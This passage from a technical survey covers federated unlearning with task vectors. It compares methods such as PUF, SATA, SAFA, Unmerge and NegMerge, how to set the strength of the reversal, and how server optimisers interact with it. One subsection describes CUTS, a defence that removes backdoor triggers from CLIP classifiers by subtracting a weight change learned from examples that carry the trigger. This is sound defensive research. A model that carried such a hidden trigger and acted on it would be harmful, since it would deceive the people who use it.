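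Task vectors normally work only on models with the same architecture and pretrained weights. Federated clients meet this requirement because they all start from one model. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) relaxes this requirement by transferring the negation from one model to another. Across 240 combinations, a coefficient of 1 lowered accuracy on the target task by 35.2 points, but also lowered it by 4.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.7 on ImageNet.

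### How a task vector differs from a client's update

A client's update and a task vector are both differences between two sets of weights, but the update starts from the current global model, which already includes every client's work, while the task vector starts from pretrained weights that no client has trained. An update also covers only one round of local training, while a task vector usually covers training until the model has learned the task. (Ilharco and colleagues found that the vector reaches nearly its final direction early in training, so a shorter run may be enough.) An update is also partly a response to the other clients' updates, which is the main reason that subtracting logged updates removes too much.

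The one-weight model shows the benefit of training each client separately from the starting point. If each client trains alone from 0 for three rounds, the retained client's task vector is 1.75 and the target client's is 8.75. Their average is 5.25, the same weight the federation reached. Subtracting half the target client's vector leaves 0.875, half of what the retained client learned alone, whereas subtracting the logged updates gave −0.375. After ten rounds the gap is much wider, at about 1.0 for the task vector and −7.0 for the logged updates, because the task vector stops growing once the client's training converges.

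The averages agree because both clients' losses have the same curvature. Wherever that holds, the federation's total change is the weighted average of the separate task vectors. If $p_c$ is the target client's share, $\tau_c$ its task vector and $\bar\tau_r$ the average vector of the retained clients, the difference that the client made is

$$D = \big(p_c\tau_c + (1-p_c)\bar\tau_r\big) - \bar\tau_r = p_c\,(\tau_c - \bar\tau_r)$$

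So the server should subtract only what distinguishes the client's vector from everyone else's. Subtracting a multiple of $\tau_c$ also removes what the clients have in common. If all clients held identical data, $D$ would be zero and the server should subtract nothing, however large $\tau_c$ was.

A task vector also stays large when the global model already fits the target client's data, whereas PUF's fresh update shrinks towards zero in that case. A client that joins and leaves before contributing anything is still a problem, because its task vector is also large but none of it is in the global model.

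### Weight disentanglement

Subtracting one task vector spares the other tasks only if the vector has no effect on their inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call this property weight disentanglement. Let $f(x;w)$ be the model's output for input $x$, and let $D_t$ be the set of inputs belonging to task $t$. No input may belong to two tasks. The model is disentangled if

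$$f\Big(x;\, w_0 + \sum_t \lambda_t\tau_t\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\, w_0 + \lambda_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \in D_t \\ f(x;\, w_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to no task}\end{cases}$$

On a picture of a car, for example, the model should behave as if the car vector were the only one present. Subtracting the digit vector would then not change any answer about cars.

Large models have this property only roughly, and only near the pretrained weights. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how often a CLIP model's prediction changed when they added a second task's vector. Changes were rare for small coefficients and common when both coefficients exceeded 1. The property also depends on pretraining. When they fine-tuned a randomly initialised vision transformer on eight tasks separately, the resulting models averaged 48.5% accuracy, but adding the eight vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as an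 untrained network. Task vectors are therefore least likely to isolate anything in models trained from scratch, which many federated experiments use.

#### Why linearising the model should help

A neural network's output depends on its weights in a nonlinear way, so the combined effect of two vectors can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed this interaction by replacing the network with its first-order approximation around the pretrained weights:

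$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\, w_0+\tau) = f(x;w_0) + \tau^{\top}\nabla_w f(x;w_0)$$

When a model's gradient with respect to its weights is fixed, each task vector adds a separate term to the output, so subtracting one vector removes only its term. Researchers call training such a model the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, after the function that determines how learning from one example changes the output on another.

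Linearity makes the effects of task vectors add up, but it does not limit each effect to its own task. That also requires $\tau^{\top}\nabla_w f(x;w_0)$ to be close to zero on the other tasks' inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found signs of this separation between tasks in a pretrained CLIP model. In their forgetting tests, they required each model to keep 95% of its ImageNet accuracy. Subtracting an ordinary task vector from the largest CLIP model lowered average target accuracy from 64.4% to 18.0%, while a linearised model's accuracy fell to 7.9%. For the smallest model, accuracy after subtraction was 24.0% with the ordinary task vector and 10.9% with the linearised model.

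*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) traces disentanglement to a property that also makes weight vectors orthogonal (at right angles). A method that directly promotes this orthogonality improved several forms of task arithmetic. Ilharco and colleagues had earlier found that vectors for different tasks are nearly orthogonal. The largest exceptions were between similar tasks, such as those for two datasets of digits.

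Clients in a federation often hold similar data. Ten hospitals training one tumour detector, for example, all hold scans of the same organ. The condition that no input belongs to two tasks therefore fails, and linearising the model can't restore it.

### When negation provably works

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, proved how the relation between two tasks affects negation. Their model contains the first task's vector in full and an amount $s$ of the second's:

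$$w = w_0 + \tau_1 + s\,\tau_2$$

At $s = 1$ the model contains both task vectors. Subtracting $\tau_2$ with an unlearning coefficient $\lambda$ leaves $s = 1-\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, $s = 0$ and $\tau_2$ is absent. A larger $\lambda$ makes $s$ negative, so the model includes $\tau_2$ with its sign reversed.

Each task has one pattern, a unit vector $\mu$. An example is a sequence of tokens, and its label is +1 or −1 depending on whether $\mu$ or $-\mu$ appears more often. The inner product $\alpha = \mu_1^{\top}\mu_2$ is positive for aligned tasks, zero for unrelated ones and negative for contradictory ones. Unlearning succeeds if the error on the first task stays small while the error on the second exceeds a fixed constant. The second column below gives the values of $s$ for which the theorem guarantees this, where $c$ is a positive constant.

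| Tasks | Values of $s$ in the theorem | Best $s$ in the experiment | First task, accuracy (%) | Second task, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, $\alpha = 0$ | zero or below | −0.6 | 95.0 | 50.3 |
| Contradictory, $\alpha < 0$ | negative, down to the order of $-1/\alpha^2$ | −1.0 | 94.2 | 5.0 |
| Aligned, $0 < \alpha < 1-c$ | from 0 to $c/2$ | 0 | 95.2 | 90.5 |

The other columns come from a test in which a pretrained vision transformer classified red and green digits as odd or even. In the first dataset, 95% of odd digits were red. Li and colleagues varied the second dataset so that the link between colour and parity was absent, reversed or nearly the same as in the first. They then looked for the value of $s$ that gave the widest gap between the accuracies on the two tasks. Negation reduced accuracy on the second task to chance when the tasks were unrelated. For aligned tasks,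 no value of $s$ removed the second task while preserving the first.

The theorem assumes a wide transformer with one layer and one attention head, trained from random weights. It also assumes two labels, one pattern per task, uninformative tokens that are orthogonal to the pattern, and a hinge loss, which is zero once the model is right by a sufficient margin. Fine-tuning must use large batches and run long enough to learn the task. A federated image classifier violates several of these conditions, so the theorem indicates which cases are hard but does not give a usable coefficient.

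Li and colleagues also define success differently from the retrained standard. In the aligned case at $s = 0$, the model contains nothing from the second dataset but still classifies 90.5% of it correctly, because it learned nearly the same rule from the first dataset. They count this as failed unlearning. For a departing client it would be perfect removal, since the retrained model would score the same. In practice, a federation's server has only one jointly trained model, so it can't set $s$ to zero by leaving a vector out.

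### SATA: a separate vector for each client

Santi, Salami and Calderara (2025), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Removal in Federated Learning with High Data Heterogeneity*, prepare for removal in advance. Every client trains two models from the same pretrained weights. One takes part in the federation as usual. The client trains the other only on its own data and keeps the resulting "standalone" task vector $\tau_k^{sa}$ to itself. When client $c$ leaves, it sends that vector to the server, which computes

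$$w' = w_T - \lambda\,\tau_c^{sa}$$

The method, SATA (stand-alone task arithmetic), trains both models in the NTK regime. It roughly doubles each client's training and requires every client to store an extra vector the size of the model. But removal takes a single message, and the client no longer needs its data when it leaves. The server still has to trust the vector it receives, as it does with the last update in PUF.

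Santi and colleagues wanted a usable model after one round of communication, so that a service would not have to stop during unlearning. They tested the method with a mid-sized CLIP model on Cars-196 (photographs of 196 car models) and Resisc45 (aerial images in 45 categories). Smaller values of the parameter $\beta$ mean that the categories are divided more unevenly among the clients. Besides SATA, the table includes a variant without linearisation and a second method, SAFA, which the next part explains. Each cell gives the global model's accuracy overall and then on the target client's data, in per cent, straight after removal.

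| Data | SATA, linearised | SATA, ordinary | SAFA, linearised | SAFA, ordinary | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars-196, $\beta = 0.05$ | 20.0 / 1.5 | 52.1 / 7.2 | 74.2 / 52.5 | 75.2 / 53.7 | 86.5 / 51.0 |
| Cars-196, $\beta = 0.1$ | 44.5 / 6.4 | 53.9 / 10.5 | 76.8 / 56.9 | 75.1 / 55.6 | 86.3 / 55.8 |
| Cars-196, $\beta = 0.5$ | 2.5 / 0.3 | 48.7 / 26.2 | 79.1 / 71.0 | 80.9 / 74.0 | 87.4 / 80.1 |
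| Resisc45, $\beta = 0.05$ | 73.7 / 10.0 | 89.5 / 55.6 | 84.8 / 54.9 | 84.7 / 58.9 | 91.6 / 59.6 |
| Resisc45, $\beta = 0.1$ | 76.9 / 31.7 | 78.6 / 31.1 | 83.5 / 79.7 | 85.1 / 81.9 | 94.1 / 88.0 |
| Resisc45, $\beta = 0.5$ | 53.1 / 14.3 | 29.6 / 77.1 | 91.0 / 86.6 | 94.4 / 91.8 | 96.0 / 93.2 |

(Santi and colleagues print the same target-client figures for SATA twice, once as results on the client's test images and once as results on its training images.)

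The third row shows the worst result. With the mildest skew, subtraction cut the Cars-196 model's accuracy from 85.6% to 2.5%, making it unusable. On the target client's data it scored 0.3%, which is lower than random guessing among 196 categories would give. Santi and colleagues treat lower accuracy on these data as better and conclude that SATA outperformed its competitors. But the retrained model scored 80.1% on the same data, so compared with retraining, SATA over-forgot by almost 80 points.

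The formula for $D$ explains why mild skew is harmful. When clients hold images of similar cars, their task vectors are also similar, so subtracting one removes much of what the model learned from all of them. But similarity alone would not cause such a large drop in accuracy. Subtracting only the client's share of the average would have left most of the fine-tuning in place. Even removing all the fine-tuning would have restored the pretrained CLIP model, for which Ilharco and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 55.2% on eight tasks that included both of these datasets. The subtraction must have gone well beyond that point. Santi and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by grid search, which would have favoured overshooting if it selected for low accuracy on the target client's data.

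Linearisation usually made the results worse. The ordinary variant kept the global model more accurate in five of the six settings and came closer to the retrained model on the target client's data in five of the six. Its best result was on Resisc45 with the strongest skew, where it scored 89.5% overall and 55.6% on the target client's data, compared with 91.6% and 59.6% for retraining. In theory, subtraction should do well there because clients with strong skew hold largely different categories. On the same dataset with mild skew, the ordinary variant lowered overall accuracy to 29.6% but left accuracy on the target client's data at 77.1%, so it reduced accuracy more for the other clients than for the one being removed.

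Recovery training repaired most of the damage. At the end, the linearised Cars-196 model with mild skew was 86.3% accurate overall and 74.2% accurate on the target client's data, 7.5 points below the retrained model's final score. In four of the six settings, continuing to train without the client ended closer to the retrained model than SATA did. The exceptions were the two more skewed versions of Cars-196, where continued training left accuracy on the target client's data 10 to 13 points above the retrained model's, while SATA finished within 3 points of it. SATA may therefore have some use where skew is strong and continued training removes little of the client's influence, but the service would have run on a badly damaged model during recovery training. Santi and colleagues list mild skew as a limitation to address.

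### SAFA: rebuilding from the vectors that remain

Santi and colleagues tried the standalone vectors in another way, which they call SAFA, for stand-alone federated averaging. The server discards the global model and adds the retained clients' standalone vectors to the pretrained weights:

$$w' = w_0 + \sum_{k \neq c}\lambda_k\,\tau_k^{sa}$$

SAFA leaves the target client's vector out of the new model rather than reversing any update, which in the terms of Li and colleagues sets $s$ to zero. No retained client trained its standalone vector on a model that the target client had influenced, so the new model contains none of the target client's contribution. In the one-weight model, SAFA gives exactly the retrained value of 1.75.

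Santi and colleagues describe SAFA as slightly weaker than SATA at unlearning because its accuracy on the target client's data stays higher. This judgment treats lower accuracy as better. On Cars-196 with mild skew, the ordinary SAFA model scores 74.0% on these data, and that accuracy can only come from pretraining and the other clients. The retrained model scores higher, at 80.1%, because one round of averaging produces a weaker SAFA model overall. After recovery training, ordinary SAFA finished within 3.5 points of the retrained model on the target client's data in all six settings.

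The disadvantage of SAFA is that every retained client must supply a vector, whereas SATA needs one only from the client that leaves. The server could collect all the vectors at the start of the federation, but it would then hold a record of what a model learns from each client's data alone, with the same privacy risks as any stored update. SAFA also depends on a good pretrained model. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues summed vectors from models trained from random weights, the result performed no better than chance.

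### When nobody trained a separate vector

Most existing federations have no standalone vectors, so the server would have to estimate one afterwards. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, extract it from the trained model itself. Their starting point is the total change $\tau_m = w_T - w_0$, which mixes what the model learned from the data to be forgotten with what it learned from the rest. For each layer they look for a part $\tau_F$ to subtract by minimising

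$$\lVert(\tau_m - \tau_F)P_F\rVert^2 + a\,\lVert\tau_F P_R\rVert^2 + b\,\lVert\tau_F\rVert^2$$

$P_F$ picks out the few directions in which the layer's inputs vary most when the model processes the forget data, and $P_R$ does the same for the retained data. The first term penalises any remaining response to the forget data, the second penalises any subtraction that would affect the layer's response to the retained data, and the third keeps the subtraction small.

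The exact solution scales each forget direction by

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + b + a\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ measures its overlap with the retained directions, from 0 to 1. With $a = 9$ and $b = 0$, for example, the method would remove a direction unique to the forget data in full but only a tenth of a fully shared one. SATA has no such term and subtracts shared directions at full strength.

Tang and colleagues tested Unmerge on centrally trained models, using it to remove groups of five CIFAR-100 classes. For models that started from a pretrained ResNet-50, accuracy after Unmerge was 0.1% on the forgotten classes and 79.3% on test images, compared with 0% and 80.5% after retraining. Subtracting an ordinary task vector, obtained by fine-tuning on the forget data, gave 2.3% and 72.8%, and NegMerge, which combines several such vectors, did about as well. Unmerge took 8 seconds and needed training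 examples only for a forward pass to collect statistics about each layer's inputs. In a federation, clients could in principle compute those statistics locally.

But forgetting a client differs from forgetting a class. When Tang and colleagues asked Unmerge to forget half the images in each of five tree classes, accuracy fell equally on the half it was meant to keep. When they chose images at random, the method changed almost nothing. None of the methods they tested matched the results of retraining in either case. Data from a client that resembles all the others are much like the random selection, so Unmerge seems suited mainly to clients that hold categories nobody else has.

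They also measured distances between weights, relative to the size of the change that training had made. Two models retrained on the same data with different random choices were 0.72 to 0.73 apart, and the original model was 0.75 from a retrained one. Unmerge barely changed that distance. Closeness in weights to one particular retrained model is therefore a poor measure of whether removal has worked.

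#### Removing corruption instead of a client

*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case of an operator who discovers a backdoor or wrong labels but no longer has the training data. In its method, CUTS, the operator makes a small set of new examples with the same fault, such as images with the same trigger and the attacker's label. Fine-tuning the faulty model on these examples strengthens the fault, and subtracting a multiple of the resulting weight change reduces it. CUTS is closer to PUF's special round than to SATA because fine-tuning starts from the current model instead of the pretrained one. The important difference is that the operator creates the data, so CUTS needs no cooperation from an attacker.

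For backdoors, each corrected CLIP model's score was its clean accuracy multiplied by the share of triggered images on which the attack failed. CUTS averaged 90.3 out of 100, compared with 94.5 for models trained without the poisoned images and 54.5 for a specialised competitor, Potion. Fine-tuning on clean images scored zero because the trigger kept working. CUTS's results are strong, but the operator has to know what the trigger looks like. The results also show only that the backdoor is gone, and the attacker may still influence the model in other ways.

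With random wrong labels on 40% of CIFAR-10, CUTS raised a CLIP model's accuracy from 76.2% to 95.5%, close to the 98.5% it would have had with clean labels. A ResNet-18 trained from random weights improved only from 60.0% to 65.8%, well below the 87.4% it would have had with clean labels. This difference is consistent with Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' finding that disentanglement comes from pretraining.

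#### Keeping the components that agree

A task vector from a single fine-tuning run may be unreliable. *Machine Unlearning via Task Simplex Arithmetic* reports that task vectors change substantially with the fine-tuning settings, which makes the amount of forgetting unstable. *GDFA*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, addresses this in federated learning by comparing several vectors.

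The method first moves the global model to a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights have little effect on it. It then produces several task vectors from the data to be forgotten and, for each weight, averages only the values that share the majority sign. For instance, if three vectors change a weight by +0.3, +0.5 and −0.1, the method drops the negative value and averages the others to +0.4. The server subtracts the combined vector from the global model. In GDFA's experiments, the model lost little accuracy on the retained tasks, even with uneven data, where conflicting updates otherwise produce poorly aligned vectors.

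Agreement among the vectors shows that the target client's data reliably push a weight in one direction. Other clients' data may push it the same way, but the filter cannot detect this. The proof supporting the filter adapts the setting of Li and colleagues. It covers unrelated and contradictory tasks but omits aligned tasks, where clients have the most in common.

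## Choosing how strongly to reverse

Even a server that has found a good direction must decide how far to move. If it subtracts a vector $v$ multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$, the result lies closest to the retrained model when

$$\lambda^* = \frac{v\cdot D}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

where $D$ is again the difference that the target client made to the final model. With a single weight this is simply $D/v$. In the example where two clients trained for three rounds, the weight ended at 5.25 and retraining gave 1.75, so $D$ was 3.5. The best coefficient is 0.31 for the sum of the target client's logged updates (11.25), 0.40 for its standalone task vector (8.75) and 1.47 for a new update (2.375).

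A coefficient has meaning only relative to the vector it multiplies. Tang and colleagues had to lower theirs when they measured a network's total change from zero instead of from its pretrained weights, which makes the vector longer. They scored each model by how closely three of its accuracies matched the retrained model's, with 1 for a perfect match. With the coefficient still at 2.5, the score of one variant of Unmerge dropped from 0.94 to 0.72. Lowering the coefficient to 0.9 raised it to 0.96.

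### What the coefficient has to make up for

PUF's defaults of 2 and 20 agree for ten equal clients because a regular round weights the target client's update by its share of the participants' data. The round subtracts the update $\eta_u n_c/n$ times, where $n_c$ is the target client's number of examples and $n$ is the total across all participants. If the server keeps the coefficient $\eta_u$ at 20, it subtracts the update four times with five equal clients and ten times with two, but only a fifth of the update with a hundred.

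It might seem that the server should adjust the coefficient to keep this multiple constant. The one-weight model suggests otherwise. Suppose that training has settled, that local training closes a fraction $f$ of the distance to each client's preferred value, and that the target client has a share $p_c$ of the average. The coefficients that give the retrained value are then

$$\text{special round: } \frac{p_c}{f(1-p_c)}, \qquad \text{regular round: } \frac{1}{f(1-p_c)} - 1$$

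The −1 is there because in a regular round the retained clients' own update already moves the weight part of the way. For $f = 1/2$ the formulas give:

| Target client's share | Special round | Regular round |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1/10 | 0.22 | 1.22 |
| 1/100 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

A small client has had little influence on the model, so the server should subtract little. In a regular round, the division automatically adjusts the amount subtracted to the client's size, so one coefficient suits clients of very different sizes. In a special round, the server has to make this adjustment itself.

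The automatic adjustment fails if only some clients take part in each round. Suppose the server picks ten of a hundred equal clients every round. The target client supplies a tenth of the average in its last round but has supplied only about a hundredth of all the updates so far, so the reversal is roughly ten times too strong.

PUF's default of 20 is far above anything in the right-hand column. With ten equal clients, 20 would be correct if $f$ were about 0.05, meaning that one round of local training covers a twentieth of the distance to the weights that best fit the client's data. That is plausible for a large network, though a network has no single best-fitting set of weights.

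The right coefficient depends on the length of local training, which changes $f$. The client in the earlier comparison with gradient ascent starts at 6, has a local optimum of 10 and closes a fifth of the remaining distance at each step. To bring the weight down to the retrained value of 2, the server needs a coefficient of 5 if the client takes one step, 1.49 if it takes five and 1.01 if it takes twenty. A client with more data takes more steps in each pass, so in a regular round a larger dataset increases both its share of the average and the length of its update.

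A falling learning rate also shortens updates. For the ResNet-18, Mora and colleagues started at 0.1 and multiplied the rate by 0.998 after every round, which leaves 0.067 after 200 rounds and 0.0135 after 1,000. If update length falls in proportion, a coefficient of 2 at round 200 is equivalent to a coefficient of about 10 at round 1,000.

The hardest case is a model that already fits the target client's data. As the new update shrinks towards zero, the best coefficient grows without limit. In the special-round formula, a client with a 90% share needs a coefficient of 18. For a real network, a very large coefficient would not help, because the remaining update is mostly noise from random batch order, and the coefficient multiplies that noise too.

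### Too little, too much and twice over

In the two-client example, the target client's new update from a weight of 5.25 is +2.375, half the distance to 10. The table shows the effect of a special round with various coefficients, and how many recovery rounds the retained client then needs to bring the weight within 0.1 of 2, that client's optimum.

| Coefficient | Weight after reversal | Recovery rounds |
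|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.25 | 6 |
| 1 | 2.875 | 4 |
| 1.47 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 4 | −4.25 | 6 |

A coefficient of 4 overshoots so far that recovery takes as long as it would with no reversal. But recovery time grows slowly with the size of the error, because each round halves the remaining distance, so doubling the error adds only one round. The loss here is bowl-shaped, so recovery always ends at the same point. In a neural network, the coefficient can also affect where recovery ends.

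An operator who finds that one negation has removed too little might ask the client for another update and negate that too. Doing so loses the protection against runaway growth that distinguishes PUF from gradient ascent. Ordinary local training limits the length of an update from a given starting point, but each negation moves the starting point farther from the target client's preferred value. With a coefficient of 2, the first negation moves the weight from 4.75 away from that value to 9.5 away. The client's next update is then twice as long, so negating it increases the distance to 19, and a third negation increases it to 38. In general, each negation multiplies the distance by $1 + \lambda f$.

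Splitting one strong reversal into several weaker ones doesn't help. Two negations with a coefficient of 1 leave the weight 10.7 from the target client's preferred value, while a single negation with a coefficient of 2 leaves it 9.5 away. If the first attempt was too weak, it is safer to restore the weights saved before the reversal and subtract the same update with a larger coefficient.

### How sensitive PUF is to its coefficient

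Mora and colleagues varied the coefficient and the number of passes that the departing client makes through its data. For each combination, they recorded the final gap in forget accuracy between the unlearned model and the retrained model, and the number of recovery rounds needed to match the retrained model's test accuracy. Increasing either the coefficient or the number of passes narrowed the gap but lengthened recovery. They recommend raising the coefficient rather than the number of passes, since that requires no extra computation from the client.

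They also report that PUF isn't very sensitive to the coefficient, since a cluster of settings performed well, including on the prostate scans. The same two defaults worked for both a ResNet and a vision transformer, which supports using them. However, all their classification experiments used ten clients, so the defaults have been tested with little variation in the number of clients, which most directly changes the strength of a regular round.

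The test with two departing clients suggests that the strength of the reversal matters. If that test used the usual coefficients, the regular round was twice as strong as the special one. The regular round brought forget accuracy about three to four points closer to the retrained model's, but recovery took about two and a half times as long. The two kinds of round differ in other ways, but they performed similarly when one client left and their strengths were equal.

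When cryptography hides individual updates, the departing client must negate its updates and scale them by the coefficient itself, and the server has to trust that the client used the agreed coefficient.

### Controls other than a multiplier

Projected ascent limits the model's distance from a reference model. In the two-client example, the reference after three rounds is 3.25, so a radius of 1.5 would give the retrained value. A radius has an advantage over a coefficient when the model fits the target client's data so well that a new update would be tiny, because ascent can still move the model the full radius from the reference, given enough steps. But Halimi and colleagues' method has several other settings to tune besides the radius, whereas PUF adds only the coefficient to those of ordinary training.

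*VeriFi* (2022) proposes a gentler control called scale-to-unlearn. The server multiplies the departing client's update by a number between 0 and 1 and the other clients' updates by a number of at least 1, so no update changes sign. This can have the same effect as negation. Once training has settled, the clients' weighted updates cancel, so enlarging the retained clients' updates moves the model in the same direction as negating the departing client's. At that point, PUF's regular round with a coefficient of 20 is equivalent to scale-to-unlearn with the retained clients' updates multiplied by 21 and the departing client's by almost zero.

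The two methods differ while the model is still improving for all clients, because the clients' updates then share a component that negation removes and scale-to-unlearn enlarges. Scale-to-unlearn should therefore do less damage early in training, but it can't push the model away from anything the retained clients' data also reinforce.

For SATA, Santi and colleagues searched a grid of coefficients together with the learning rates for the two models each client trains, and repeated the search for every level of skew in the data. An operator could hardly do the same. The operator can try many coefficients when a client leaves, but the client trained its standalone vector long before, at whatever learning rate the federation had chosen. The operator also can't see how skewed the clients' data are. Even with this search, SATA left the Cars-196 model with 2.5% accuracy at the mildest skew, so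 the quality of the result depends on which score the search maximises.

The shape of the loss also affects how precisely the coefficient must be set. *GDFA* notes that a model in a sharp region of the loss can lose a lot of knowledge after a small change to its weights. Moving the model to a flat region first, as GDFA does, should widen the range of coefficients that leave it usable.

### Merging many task vectors

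The strength of a task-vector subtraction depends on the fine-tuning as well as the coefficient. *NegMerge* (Kim, Han and Choe, 2024) found that accuracy on the data to be forgotten varied by up to 15 percentage points depending on the fine-tuning settings. The usual remedy is to fine-tune the model $n$ times with different settings, try $m$ coefficients on each resulting vector and keep the best of the $mn$ combinations. With 30 vectors and 20 coefficients, this requires 600 tests.

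NegMerge combines the vectors first. For each weight, it checks whether all $n$ vectors have the same sign. If they do, it averages their values, and if even one differs, it leaves the weight unchanged. GDFA's filter is looser because it uses the majority sign. Kim and colleagues reason that the unwanted data move a weight in the same direction whatever the settings, while movements whose direction varies come from the settings. NegMerge still has to search over coefficients, but only for one vector, which takes 20 tests instead of 600.

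Kim and colleagues merged 30 vectors for CLIP, produced by varying the strength and number of random distortions applied to the training images. The merged vector changed only 5–10% of the weights, compared with 50–60% for other ways of merging. It lowered the smallest CLIP model's average accuracy on eight target tasks to 20.8%, compared with 23.6% for the best single vector and 22.5% for a plain average. ImageNet accuracy was about 60% in each case. To test the reasoning about signs, they also subtracted only the values whose signs conflicted. This left accuracy on photographs of cars at 40.2%, while subtracting the values whose signs agreed lowered it to 27.4%. Ten vectors worked about as well as 30, but five were noticeably worse on cars.

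Kim and colleagues also removed a random tenth of a classifier's training images, which resembles the departure of one of ten clients with similar data. They compared the result with a retrained model on four measures: accuracy on the removed, retained and test images, and resistance to a membership inference attack. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average difference was 1.07 points with NegMerge and 1.62 with the best single vector. The single vector was closer on the removed images, with 94.9% accuracy compared with 96.6% for NegMerge and 94.8% for retraining, so NegMerge's advantage came from the other measures. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, both methods failed. After NegMerge, the model scored 76.0% on the retained images and 71.9% on the removed ones, while the retrained model scored 100.0% and 63.6%.

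Tang and colleagues found little difference between NegMerge and a single negated vector when removing whole classes. At their best settings, both methods either lost 1 to 13 points of accuracy on the retained data or left up to 26% accuracy on the forgotten classes. Any larger coefficient pushed accuracy on the retained data towards chance. They merged only three vectors, fewer than Kim and colleagues recommend, so they did not test NegMerge at its strongest.

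In a federation, the target client would have to fine-tune the model ten or more times before leaving. Kim and colleagues don't count this as extra computation, because anyone searching for good settings would do the same training anyway. But it would be noticeably more work for a phone that would otherwise have sent one PUF update.

### Choosing without a retrained model

Nearly all these experiments rely on a retrained model, which an operator doesn't have. Tang and colleagues selected every setting, for their own method and its competitors, with a score that uses the retrained model and the test set, and they describe this as common practice. Mora and colleagues also judged their coefficients by the distance to a retrained model. The published results therefore show how well a method can do when a retrained model is already available to guide the choice of settings. Researchers have proposed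 several substitutes for that guidance.

One way to choose the strength is to monitor the damage to the model rather than how much it forgets. Ilharco and colleagues used the coefficient that produced the most forgetting while preserving 95% of the model's accuracy on ImageNet, and Kim and colleagues did the same with CLIP. An operator with a test set can apply this rule, but it only limits the damage. It always results in the strongest reversal within that limit, even when a model retrained without the target client would still do well on that client's data. If a hospital's scans resemble those of the other clients, for example, the rule would make the model forget too much.

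Tang and colleagues tested a rule for removing classes, where the operator knows that forget accuracy should end near zero. The rule is to use the smallest coefficient that brings forget accuracy to 1% or less. In Unmerge, the direction of the subtraction doesn't depend on the coefficient, so trying another value takes only one pass of the forget data through the network. On the first group of classes, the rule gave the best coefficient on the grid in five of six cases and scored 0.003 below the best in the sixth. On other groups, it scored at most 0.012 below the best. It was less reliable for networks trained from scratch on Tiny ImageNet. For one variant, no coefficient on the grid brought forget accuracy down to 1%, and for another the rule overshot and scored 0.15 below the best.

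The rule doesn't work for most departing clients because their target forget accuracy isn't zero. In Mora and colleagues' experiment with evenly divided CIFAR-100, the target was 58.0%, so pushing forget accuracy below 1% would have meant over-forgetting by 57 points.

Accuracy on ordinary test images is a better target if all the clients hold similar data. In the experiment with similar data, the retrained model did almost equally well on the target client's data and on test images, so the server could have raised the coefficient until the unlearned model's scores on the two were equal. With uneven data, the retrained model did more than 17 points worse on the target client's data than on test images, so the same procedure would have stopped far too early.

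The target client could set some of its own examples aside before training starts. A model retrained without the client has seen neither these nor the client's training examples, so it should score about equally on both sets. A gap between the two scores after the reversal is a sign that the reversal was too weak. Equal scores are weaker evidence that it was strong enough. For example, if the client is the only one with photographs of tractors, the original model may recognise its training photographs and the reserved ones equally well, while the retrained model would recognise neither.

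An operator who expects many departures could also retrain once, without one client, find the coefficient that best matches the retrained model, and reuse it for later departures. Tang and colleagues carried their settings from one group of classes to others and rarely had to change the coefficient much. In Mora and colleagues' experiment with uneven data, using one coefficient for all ten clients left forget accuracy an average of 2.4 points from the retrained model's, compared with an average gap of about 29 points before the reversal. For a stable federation, this is the most promising of the substitutes, but the operator would need to check the coefficient whenever the number of participants, the learning rate or the amount of local training changed.

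### Momentum and adaptive optimisers on the server

Mora and colleagues tested PUF only with plain averaging and a server learning rate of 1. The formulas for other server optimisers show what they would do to a negated update, but the PUF experiments did not include them.

With momentum, the server keeps a running total $m$ and moves the weights by $m$ instead of by the latest update. In one common version, $m \leftarrow \mu m + \Delta_t$, so a negated update is applied in full in the current round, at strength $\mu$ in the next, $\mu^2$ in the one after, and so on. For $\mu = 0.9$, these add up to ten times the original subtraction. A coefficient of 2 would eventually have the effect of a coefficient of 20 without momentum, and most of that effect would arrive during recovery training.

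Another version uses $m \leftarrow \mu m + (1-\mu)\Delta_t$. The total effect is correct, but only a tenth of it appears in the first round, and it takes seven rounds to reach half. An operator who tested the model right after the reversal would think the reversal was too weak and might raise the coefficient unnecessarily. In both versions, $m$ also contains the target client's earlier updates, so the server keeps adding them to the model after the client has left.

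Adam presents a different problem because it divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of squared updates, so a large negated update enlarges both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose the momentum and the average of squared updates decay by factors of 0.9 and 0.99 per round, a weight's updates have recently had a typical size of 1, and the momentum is currently zero. A negated update of size 10 then moves the weight by 0.71 times the server's learning rate, one of size 20 by 0.90 times, and one of size 100 by 0.995 times. Beyond a certain point, the coefficient hardly affects the immediate step. It still affects recovery, because the inflated denominator shrinks later steps and takes about 138 rounds to fall by half. Adagrad adds up squared updates without discounting old ones, so its slowdown would be permanent.

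A server can avoid these effects by subtracting the scaled update from the weights without passing it through the optimiser, and by resetting the running averages before recovery training.

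## Damage to what the other clients taught the model

Much of what an image classifier learns (edges, textures, the shape of a wheel) is useful to several clients. A change that makes the model worse on the target client's images will therefore often make it worse on other clients' images too.

### The first-order change in a retained client's loss

Suppose that the server moves the weights from $w$ to $w + \eta d$, where $d$ is a direction and $\eta$ a small step size. If $g_k$ is the gradient of retained client $k$'s loss at $w$, then

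$$F_k(w + \eta d) \approx F_k(w) + \eta\, g_k\cdot d$$

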